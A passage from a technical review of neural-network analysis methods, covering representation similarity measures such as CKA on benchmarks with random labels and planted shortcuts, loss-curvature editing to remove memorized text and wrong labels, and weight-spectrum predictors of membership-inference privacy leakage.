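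That should help with the pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, but it also changes what availability measures. Lim and colleagues set the last layer's weights to zero before training, so small changes in earlier layers don't affect the output. The initial kernel therefore comes entirely from the last layer, where, as in Lin's transformer, the gradients contain no information beyond the activations. Availability at that point describes the features the network learned from ImageNet.

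### Neurons and attention heads

No study has yet examined the individual parts of the networks in which Lim and colleagues measured availability, but other studies have looked for the responsible parts of networks trained on the same datasets. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The network classified over 97% of its training photographs correctly when bird and background matched, but only 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land. For each group, the researchers found the channels (filters in the network's convolutional layers) with the largest loss gradients and zeroed out as many as three of them. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the mismatched groups, but by at most 2 on the matched ones.

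Test accuracy on the mismatched groups stayed fairly stable, so You and colleagues conclude that these channels memorize individual exceptions. If so, the network handles most photographs with a rule that involves the background and stores some of the exceptions separately. Availability gives no information about this storage. The contrast may be partly an artifact, though, because a network is probably less certain about mismatched photographs, so any disturbance would flip more of its predictions on them. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CelebA, where flipping the prediction for a blond man required removing fewer neurons than for other people.

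The clearest evidence about backgrounds comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify birds without training on Waterbirds. Its image encoder's output is a sum of contributions from attention heads and other components, so researchers can calculate how much each head favors "waterbird" over "landbird". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) describes heads by the texts that best match their contributions. Zeroing the heads tied to irrelevant properties weakened the link between background and predicted bird.

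*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) identified heads by comparing their contributions instead of reading these descriptions. On photographs whose background conflicts with the bird, it looked for heads that contributed more when CLIP was wrong than when it was right. It then fixed each of these heads at its average output and strengthened the heads that recognize the bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose by more than 50% compared with other methods that need no training. This intervention supports a specific claim about which parts of the model carry information about the background, and the kernel studies have no comparable intervention.

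Researchers have also removed components smaller than attention heads. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing selected features raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.8% to 85.6% in the best of more than 40 combinations of layer and autoencoder. Nearly all the others also raised accuracy, most by much less, and one lowered it slightly.

Yeo and colleagues' method also requires the background of each photograph, either known or guessed by CLIP, much as Lim and colleagues needed it to construct their shortcut label. Text descriptions of heads and pixel maps of eigenvectors do not require it, because a person can recognize a background in either without looking for one. These two approaches could be compared fairly by running both on the same network, with a shortcut that the person examining it does not know about.

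## Random labels and planted shortcuts: what similarity scores detect

Researchers can measure how much a network trained on Waterbirds relies on the background, but they can't set the amount in advance. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) instead uses networks trained to differ in known ways. It tests 24 representation similarity measures, including CKA, on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. In the graph datasets, the network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Two of the benchmark's six tests are especially relevant here, one on networks that memorized random labels and one on networks that learned a planted shortcut.

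### Fifteen networks and 105 pairs

For the random-label test, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five networks on the same inputs. In the image version, one group received the correct labels. For the other two groups, the researchers replaced 50% or 75% of the training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing them.

The shortcut test added a small colored dot at a random place in each photograph, with a different color for each of the 100 classes. The color matched the class in 100% of the training photographs for one group and 75% for another, and was random for a third. The text version used BERT, an older language model from Google, fine-tuned on the SST2 dataset to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The shortcut was a special token in front of each review that matched the label in 55.8% (the share of the more common label), 88.9% or 100%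 of reviews.

The researchers then ran all the networks on the same test inputs and recorded the activations in the last hidden layer. In the shortcut test, these inputs had random dots or tokens. A similarity measure passes if it rates two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups.

To score a measure, one ranks all pairs of networks from most to least alike. Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, 30 of which are same-group pairs. The *precision* at each same-group pair is the share of same-group pairs among all pairs down to that point in the ranking. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is roughly the average of these precisions. If there were only three same-group pairs, ranked 1, 2 and 5, the precisions would be 1, 1 and 3/5, and the AUPRC would be about 0.87. A perfect score of 1.00 means that every same-group pair ranks above every pair from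 different groups.

I treat 0.17 as the chance score for three groups, because one measure gave the same value to every pair of certain image networks and scored 0.17 in the published results. I would expect random guessing to score about the overall share of same-group pairs, which is 30/105, or 0.29. The lower score would make sense if each cross-group pair counts twice, since 30/180 is 0.17. For two groups, counting cross-group pairs twice gives a chance score of 0.29.

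### No measure wins everywhere

The table below compares CKA with four other measures. *Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. *Jaccard similarity* finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in each network and measures how much the two sets overlap. The *distance-table difference* subtracts one network's table of distances between inputs from the other's, without rescaling them. *Concentricity* is the average cosine between each input's activations and the network's mean activations, and the measure is the difference between the two networks' values. The networks are ResNet18 on ImageNet100 (photographs from 100 classes), BERT on SST2, and the graph network GraphSAGE on Flickr (linked photographs).

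| AUPRC | ResNet18: random labels | ResNet18: shortcuts | BERT: random labels | BERT: shortcuts | GraphSAGE: random labels | GraphSAGE: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Distance-table difference | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
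| Concentricity | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

CKA perfectly separated the ResNet18 networks both by how much they had memorized and by their shortcuts, but did much worse on BERT. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on BERT's shortcuts. Concentricity almost perfectly separated the BERT networks by how much they had memorized, but did only slightly better than chance on the shortcuts. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that people should choose a measure to suit the task.

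One might conclude from this table that CKA works on images and fails on text. The full results don't support that:

| CKA's AUPRC | Random labels | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/32, CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 1.00 | 0.94 |
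| GAT, Flickr | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| GAT, OGBN-Arxiv | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs, MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and OGBN-Arxiv is a citation network. ViT-L/32 is a large image transformer, SmolLM2 is a newer language model with 1.7 billion weights, and GAT is another graph network. The most consistent result was CKA's score of 1.00 on shortcuts for all five convolutional image networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) on both image datasets. But changing only the dataset moved ResNet18's score on random labels from 1.00 to 0.45, and GAT went from near chance to perfect on both tests.

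SmolLM2's scores are high partly because its test was easier. Its random-label test had only two groups, one with correct labels and one with entirely random labels. All the SmolLM2 networks also started from the same pretrained model, whereas the BERT networks started from models pretrained with different random seeds, so BERT networks in the same group already differed before fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of a third language model, ALBERT, also had a common starting point, and CKA scored only 0.58 on their SST2 shortcuts.

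Another problem with the random-label results for text is that a measure could separate the groups by their outputs without detecting memorization. Klabunde and colleagues drew the random labels from a set of five new labels unrelated to the data, so a network trained on them had to produce different outputs as well as memorize.

Differences that nobody planted seem harder to detect. The benchmark also includes sets of ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and checks whether less similar networks differ more in accuracy. On ImageNet100, CKA's rank correlation with the difference in accuracy was between $-0.26$ and $0.36$ for the seven image architectures. The networks may have been too similar in accuracy for CKA to detect much difference. On CIFAR-100, the correlation reached 0.90 for ViT-L/32 but was $-0.20$ for ResNet18.

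### When memorizing networks have little in common

Some of the low scores on random labels may reflect a problem with the test. A score of 0.42 appears surprisingly often. Procrustes and Jaccard got it for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and Procrustes and several other measures got it for the image transformer ViT-B/32 on ImageNet100. In all these cases, the same-group pair was more alike in exactly half of the comparisons with a cross-group pair that shared one of its networks.

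A measure that guessed would also be right half of the time, but its AUPRC would be much lower. Both numbers fit a particular ordering. Call the groups C (correct labels), H (half random) and M (mostly random), and suppose that the measure ranks the pairs as

$$CC > CH > CM > HH > HM > MM.$$

This ordering gives an AUPRC of about 0.42. For networks in C, same-group pairs always rank above cross-group pairs. For networks in H, they rank above pairs with M but below pairs with C, and for networks in M, they always rank below cross-group pairs. Across all three groups, same-group pairs rank higher in half of the comparisons.

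If this is what happened, the measures did detect memorization, because networks were more alike the more correct labels they had received, and two networks that had memorized most of their labels were the least alike. That seems reasonable, since there are many ways to memorize and no reason for two networks to end up with the same one. In the graph version, each seed also had its own random labels, so networks in the same group memorized different labels. The individual similarity values would show whether this explanation is right.

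CKA also discards the overall size of the activations, which can be informative about memorization. Klabunde and colleagues tested a simple measure that takes the difference between the lengths of two networks' mean activation vectors. On random labels, it separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly on both image datasets, including CIFAR-100, where CKA scored 0.45. But it is not a general detector of memorization either, because on CIFAR-100 it scored only 0.58 for ResNet34 and 0.59 for ResNet101.

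### A small direction that carries the behavior

CKA can also miss a difference because the difference takes up too little of the variance. Suppose that a layer has two uncorrelated units, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second, and that the behavior we care about depends only on the second. Now delete the second unit. CKA between the original layer and the damaged one is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{100^2}}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{10001}}\approx 0.99995.$$

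The behavior is gone, but the two layers are practically identical by CKA. Deleting the first unit instead leaves the behavior intact and lowers CKA to 0.01.

The variances enter the formula as squares, which makes the problem worse. In general, if the principal components of a layer have variances $\lambda_i$ and we delete some of them, then

$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

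The second unit has 1% of the total variance but only 0.01% of the sum of squares. The next layer can still give the unit a large effect by multiplying its small activation by a large weight.

Other measures weight the directions differently. Procrustes depends on the unsquared share of variance that remains. In the example, deleting the second unit moves it by about 0.5% of its range, around 100 times as much as for CKA. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds combinations of units in the two networks that correlate as strongly as possible, and its simplest score is the average of these correlations. It ignores variance, so deleting either unit reduces the score from 1 to 0.5. This makes CCA sensitive to low-variance directions, whether they matter or contain only noise.

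Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this trade-off in real networks. They deleted principal components of BERT's 768-unit last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the damaged layer differed more from the original than BERT models with different random seeds differ from each other.

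| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the damage, when only about 23 of the 768 components remained. Projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the more important combinations, detected the damage much earlier. But it failed the opposite test, in which corresponding layers of two networks with different seeds should score as fairly similar. By this measure, the seventh layers of two such networks were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better on this test.

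Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes as a good compromise. In the larger benchmark, it was consistently in the better half of the measures, but it was far from the best on random labels. Ding and colleagues also found that similarity measures could sometimes predict how well networks do on unfamiliar data, but on one set of models no measure did better than chance.

CKA can also fall a lot when the behavior stays the same. In the two-unit example, multiply the second unit's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network computes exactly the same outputs as before, but CKA between the old and new layer is

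$$\frac{100^2+10^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{100^2+100^2}}\approx 0.71.$$

With a factor of 100, it drops to 0.02. Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that they could often change CKA easily by modifying a trained network's representations, without much effect on its behavior. They urge caution with measures that align activations. So neither a CKA near 1 nor a low CKA establishes whether there is an important difference.

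### Simple features take up more room

Important features don't reliably have a large variance, because a feature's variance depends on several things besides its importance. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025), networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and the features they learn first tend to dominate their representations. Training a network on the complex feature first narrows the gap between the two. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found similar biases toward features that are common in the data, and biases that depend on a feature's position in a sequence.

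Learning order is only part of the explanation. Lampinen et al. point out that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but that a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not. For example, a network that must detect whether exactly one of two conditions $a$ and $b$ holds could have one unit for "$a$ but not $b$" and another for "$b$ but not $a$", and add them. Another network could have one unit for "$a$ or $b$" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Both networks compute the same feature, but no linear transformation turns one pair of units into the other, so a similarity measure may rate them as different.

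As a result, these comparisons can show only some of the features a network uses. Lampinen et al. found that networks trained on both an easy task and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone. This bias is a problem for alignment because testing is also likely to miss behaviors that are complex and rare in the training data.

The bias toward simple features fits the results for image networks fairly well. The color of a dot is a simple feature, and all the networks in a group learned the same colors, so those that learned the dot probably arranged the test photographs by color in much the same way, which CKA could easily detect. Memorized labels follow no simple rule, and CKA was less reliable on them. BERT is the exception, since CKA did worse on its shortcuts than on its random labels, although the five new labels may have made the random-label test easier.

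### Using a score on an unknown network

Even a perfect AUPRC has limited practical value if the behavior is easy to measure directly. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) argues that similarity measures should be judged by whether they distinguish models that behave differently, not just models with different origins. Klabunde and colleagues did check behavior by measuring each network's accuracy and removing groups that overlapped too much. For example, they dropped the image networks trained with dots that matched the class 25% or 50% of the time.

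This makes the groups more trustworthy, but it also means accuracy alone can largely separate them, because a network that follows the dots makes many more mistakes on photographs with random dots. CKA needs no labels, but the benchmark computed it on those same photographs, which someone who had never thought of colored dots would not have. A more useful test would compute CKA on photographs where the dots still match the classes, so that both kinds of networks give the right answers. The tangent kernel had a similar limitation on Waterbirds, because constructing the shortcut label required knowing the backgrounds.

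CKA only compares networks, so checking a single downloaded model would require reference networks trained on the same task, some known to use the shortcut and some known not to. Training those would require already knowing about the shortcut. Even then, low similarity to the clean networks could come from colored dots, random labels or something nobody has thought of. It could also come from noisy images, since in another of the benchmark's tests CKA scored 0.90 at separating ResNet18 networks by how much random noise researchers added to their training images.

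Similarity scores seem more useful when someone has many networks that are supposed to be alike. If a company trained fifteen models and CKA showed three distinct clusters, the company would learn that something differed between the runs without having to guess what it was, though it would then have to find the cause by other means. Comparing two BERT networks with CKA takes about a tenth of a second, whereas Engel and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to compute a full tangent kernel of ResNet18.

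Klabunde and colleagues did no circuit analysis of their networks, so we cannot compare the two approaches directly. Researchers can show that a network relies on the dot by recoloring it and seeing whether the prediction changes. A circuit analysis would have to add an explanation of where the network processes the color and how that affects the output. Researchers could use activation patching on two versions of a photograph that differ only in the dot to find the channels that carry its color, and then remove those channels. If accuracy on photographs with random dots then recovered, this would be good evidence that they had found the shortcut, and it would give them a way to repair the network without retraining it. In the group where the dot was right 75% of the time, they could also examine how the network combines the dot with the object.

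Researchers could also use circuits to test the benchmark's assumption that networks in the same group work alike. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behavior may differ internally. They suggest that future tests group networks by the internal features that sparse autoencoders find in them. For the networks trained on random labels, this might show whether they shared a mechanism that CKA didn't detect or had no common mechanism.

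## Memorized text and labels: loss curvature against localization

Networks that had memorized random labels often scored as dissimilar to one another, perhaps because each stored its exceptions differently. Researchers can use loss curvature to look for such exceptions inside a single network. They have also applied it to language models, which can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including private or copyrighted ones.

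### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Suppose one husky in the training data is labeled "lion". The classifier's general rule gives this photograph an output of $-5$, but the output should be $+5$ to match the label, so the network has to add 10 here and nothing elsewhere. It could do this with a hidden unit that has an activation of 10 on this photograph, 0 on all others, and an outgoing weight of 1. For squared error, the curvature of one example's loss with respect to a weight is the square of the output's gradient. The gradient for the outgoing weight is the unit's activation, so the curvature is $10^2=100$, and a small change to the weight quickly spoils the memorized answer. A unit that helps compute the general rule might have an activation of $1$ or $-1$ on every photograph, so its outgoing weight would have a curvature of 1 on each.

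The memorized photograph therefore sits at a sharp point of the loss. But the order reverses when we average over 1,000 photographs:

$$\text{shared: }\frac{1000\times 1}{1000}=1,\qquad \text{private: }\frac{1\times 100+999\times 0}{1000}=0.1.$$

Sorting directions in weight space by average curvature puts the general rule near the top and the exceptions near the bottom. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire proposed this ordering in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) and used it to remove memorized material from networks.

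The same arithmetic suggests that the sorting should fail when a memorized example is repeated or a useful skill is rarely needed. If the data contained ten copies of the mislabeled husky, the average curvature of its private direction would be 1, the same as that of the shared direction. If only one example in a thousand required a useful skill, and the skill had a curvature of 1 on those examples, its average would be 0.001, below that of the memorized label. Average curvature depends on how widely the network uses a direction, which is not quite the same as whether that direction generalizes.

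### The curvature basis

Computing the curvature exactly is infeasible for a large model. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 11,000 columns has 44 million entries, so its Fisher matrix would have about $2\times10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues instead use *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC starts from the fact that the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$ is, for one token, the outer product $ga^\top$. Here $a$ is the vector of activations going into $W$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. The Fisher matrix averages products of four numbers, two from $g$ and two from $a$. K-FAC averages the two pairs separately:

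$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top],\quad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the matrix above, $G$ and $A$ together have only 137 million entries. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens of training text. They computed the gradients with next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires, so the method needs no labels.

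If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_iv_j^\top$ is a direction in weight space with approximate curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. These directions form the *curvature basis*, and we can write the layer's weights in it:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j.$$

To edit the layer, Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the largest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ that together make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set all other $C_{ij}$ to zero.

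K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately, which is accurate only if they vary independently. That is clearly false for a memorized example, but here the error may help. Suppose an input pattern and a gradient pattern both occur only on the same single example out of 1,000, and their joint direction has a curvature of 100 on that example. The exact average is $100/1000=0.1$, but K-FAC divides by 1,000 twice and gives 0.0001. It therefore ranks such directions even lower, while a direction that every example uses keeps its place.

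Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text activates the flat directions more than ordinary text does. They compared passages that OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, could recite with ordinary text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activation in the flattest half of the directions was 23% higher on recited passages, while activation in the most curved tenth was 26% higher on ordinary text. In the bands between, the difference shifted toward ordinary text with each step up in curvature.

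### Removing the flat directions

For the main test, the researchers collected passages from the training data that the model continued correctly for 48 tokens. They used half to tune the edits and half for evaluation. They also used 512 famous quotations, whose last eight tokens the model could recite, only for evaluation. The edit kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

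They compared it with two alternatives. *BalancedSubnet*, the most effective method in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), learns which individual weights to delete. It raises the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping the loss on other text low, so it needs that list in advance. The other ignores curvature and drops the smallest singular values of the weight matrix, which requires no data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

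| | Training passages recited | Unseen quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-2 7B**, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| **OLMo-2 1B**, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| Singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

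The result on the quotations is the most impressive. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on, while the curvature edit also suppressed recitation that nobody had identified in advance. An aggregate statistic should have this kind of advantage over a method that starts from a list of known problems.

It is less clear that the edit works because of curvature. On the 7B model, an edit based on plain singular values did about as well while changing one layer instead of three. The difference was 1.4 percentage points, or seven of 512 quotations. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a trained matrix may be most sensitive to the directions in which its inputs vary most, so its large singular values would roughly correspond to the high-curvature directions. They did not test this directly. On the 1B model, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations, so the two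 orderings are not interchangeable.

Exact recitation is also fragile. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time, independently, completes 48 tokens without an error only about 3% of the time. General damage to the model could therefore account for part of the drop, and every edit did some damage, as measured by perplexity. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by more on the 7B model but left most quotations intact, which is evidence against this explanation. Removing randomly chosen components until perplexity rose by the same amount would be a better control.

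The edit also did not erase the text. Shifting the position of the prompt roughly doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens with the edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 with BalancedSubnet. In sample outputs, the edited 7B model continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Under the averaging argument, text with so many copies would be expected to survive, but one example is weak evidence.

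The edit also needs some supervision. Computing the curvature requires no labels, but Merullo and colleagues chose the layers to edit by trying many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorized. They hope that a better understanding will make this step unnecessary. Until then, applying the method to a new model requires at least some examples of what it has memorized.

### Wrong labels in a vision transformer

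Images provide a stricter test because a mislabeled photograph has a correct label that the model can recover. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-weight vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. They then kept 75% of the curvature in the MLPs of the first and last layers.

| | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to the same images | Validation accuracy |
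|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The edited network became more accurate on new images, so general damage cannot explain this result. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. After the edit, the network also gave the mislabeled images their true labels about as often as it had correctly classified new images before the edit. It had apparently learned the general rule for these images too, but the flat directions had overridden it.

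Using singular values instead of curvature removed just as much memorization but recovered less accuracy. Curvature therefore seems to help mainly by sparing what is useful.

### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit to OLMo-2 7B reduced other abilities as well as recitation. Across several benchmarks, the model kept 95 to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and only 66 to 74% on arithmetic.

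The curvature edit damaged some abilities but not others. Accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until the last sum, where it wrote $20+80+160=220$. Accuracy on a difficult set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at 26%. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions such as "not true and false" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy on the word problems much less, to 61.0%, so the curvature edit's wider reach comes with a larger loss of accuracy on them.

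Accuracy fell more on rarer facts. It barely changed on relations that appear often in text, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on naming a company's chief executive. The averaging argument predicts this pattern, because more of the training text uses the common facts.

Merullo and colleagues could partly predict which tasks the model would do worse on by measuring how strongly each task activated the flat directions in the edited layers. On this measure, arithmetic resembled recited text, and questions with a source resembled ordinary text. They showed this for four tasks, so the pattern is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

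The Fourier circuit for modular addition generalizes perfectly, but if a language model contained one, the circuit would still have low curvature when averaged over a corpus with little arithmetic. Low curvature therefore does not show that the model memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure as well as narrow tricks. Someone would have to examine the circuit to tell these apart.

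### Exact curvature in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without the K-FAC approximation. They used ResNet-20, an image network small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, and trained it on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. To force memorization, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then projected one layer's weights onto the top $k$ eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix and varied $k$.

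In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their learned labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, and no value of $k$ separated them. The effect depends on the layer, which may be why Merullo and colleagues had to search for the right layers.

With 10% wrong labels instead of noise images, the result also depended on which examples were used to compute the Fisher matrix. When the researchers used only correctly labeled photographs, the top eigenvectors favored the true classes in most of the layers they highlight and in the whole network. When they included mislabeled photographs, the separation weakened in a late layer and broke down for the whole network. In practice, however, someone who could pick out the correctly labeled examples would already know what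 the network had memorized.

The vision transformer may have avoided this problem because Merullo and colleagues computed its curvature from only 10,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. More than 99% of the memorized images therefore contributed nothing to the average. If this is the reason, computing the curvature on fresh data from the same source would work at least as well and would not require knowing which labels are wrong.

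Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each example contributes to each eigenvector. Real photographs dominated the top of the first layer's spectrum and noise images dominated the bottom, as expected from the averaging argument. But correctly and incorrectly labeled photographs contributed in a constant ratio throughout the spectrum. The argument is therefore incomplete for wrong labels, even though the edit partly works on them.

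Memorized examples may also share more of the network than the argument assumes. Removing the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image from the network lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same with a real photograph left accuracy on the training photographs at 99.8%. The noise images evidently shared some machinery, perhaps for recognizing noise.

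A linear model makes the trade-off explicit. Give each of $n$ training examples $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify the example but carry no information about its label. If some labels are wrong, least squares will use the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcodes' coefficients after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

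$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With $n=1000$, $r=10$ and $d=330$, the reduction is about half of $\sigma^2$. In practice, however, one has to find the barcodes from the spectrum of the data. The barcode features have variance 1, and an informative feature with variance below $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, or 1.58 here, disappears among them. Removing the low end of the spectrum then removes that feature too, as may have happened to arithmetic in OLMo-2. When few labels are wrong, it is best to remove nothing.

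### Warning signs in diffusion models

Curvature might also reveal when a model has started to memorize. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images from noise and sometimes reproduce a training image. They measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the image $x$ instead of the weights, as the sum of squared second derivatives $\lVert\nabla_x^2\ell\rVert_F^2$.

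They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images and periodically generated 10,000 images to count copies of training images. Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising while that share was still flat. On small portraits, a gap between curvature on training images and on held-out images opened at about the step where copying accelerated. On ImageNet images, the held-out loss kept falling throughout, so it did not indicate that copying had begun.

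This could save a lot of computation, since generating thousands of pictures at every checkpoint is slow. It is only moderately useful as an early warning, because the gap opened when copying took off rather than well before, and on ImageNet it peaked at around step 100,000, when most of the models were already copying. The obvious alternative is the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which takes less computation than second derivatives.

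Once a model copied heavily, it reproduced every training image, but some much more often than others, and an image's own curvature did not predict how often. Sule and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the change in the log-probability of generating an image when the training data includes it. They prove bounds on this change that involve the image's curvature under a model trained without it. Applying these bounds directly would require retraining the model once per image.

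### Weight spectra and privacy

A model can leak information about its training data without reproducing any of it. In a *membership inference attack*, someone uses the model's outputs to guess whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training set. The strongest attacks train dozens of comparison models, some with the record and some without it. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) asked whether WeightWatcher's statistics, which require only the model's weights, could make this training unnecessary.

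They trained 44 plain networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a numerical tabular dataset, and attacked each using 64 comparison models. Besides the tail exponent $\alpha$, they computed the *log $\alpha$-norm*, which combines $\alpha$ with the scale of the spectrum, and the *stable rank*, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/\lVert W\rVert_2^2$. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is 10 for a matrix with ten equal singular values and close to 1 if a single one dominates. The table gives the rank correlations of these measures with the attack's overall success and with the share of members it identified when it misclassified only one non-member in 1,000 as a member.

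| | Overall: CIFAR-10 | Overall: Volkert | Few false alarms: CIFAR-10 | Few false alarms: Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | $-0.44$ |
| Log $\alpha$-norm | $-0.50$ | 0.10 | $-0.55$ | $-0.41$ |
| $\alpha$ | $-0.08$ | 0.61 | $-0.36$ | $-0.37$ |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | $-0.34$ |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | $-0.13$ | $-0.37$ |

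Stable rank tracked overall leakage better than the usual indicator, the gap between training and test accuracy. Combining the accuracy gap with the logarithm of the stable rank worked better than using either alone, and explained 82% of the variance in overall attack success on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert.

But stable rank may just reflect network size. Larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank, and larger networks can store more individual records. Preen and Smith describe stable rank as mainly a proxy for capacity in their experiment. The natural baseline to compare it with is the number of weights. The theory behind WeightWatcher also associates low stable rank with good generalization, whereas these networks were more accurate when their stable rank was high, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57.

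The few-false-alarms columns matter more for privacy, because an attacker who can identify even a few people with near certainty does harm. In those columns, stable rank did not predict vulnerability on CIFAR-10, and its relationship with vulnerability was reversed on Volkert. The log $\alpha$-norm had a consistent but only moderately strong relationship with vulnerability across both datasets. Used alone to flag the most vulnerable networks, it ranked a vulnerable network above a safe one 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on Volkert. That might help a hospital decide which models to audit first, but the hospital would still need to audit them.

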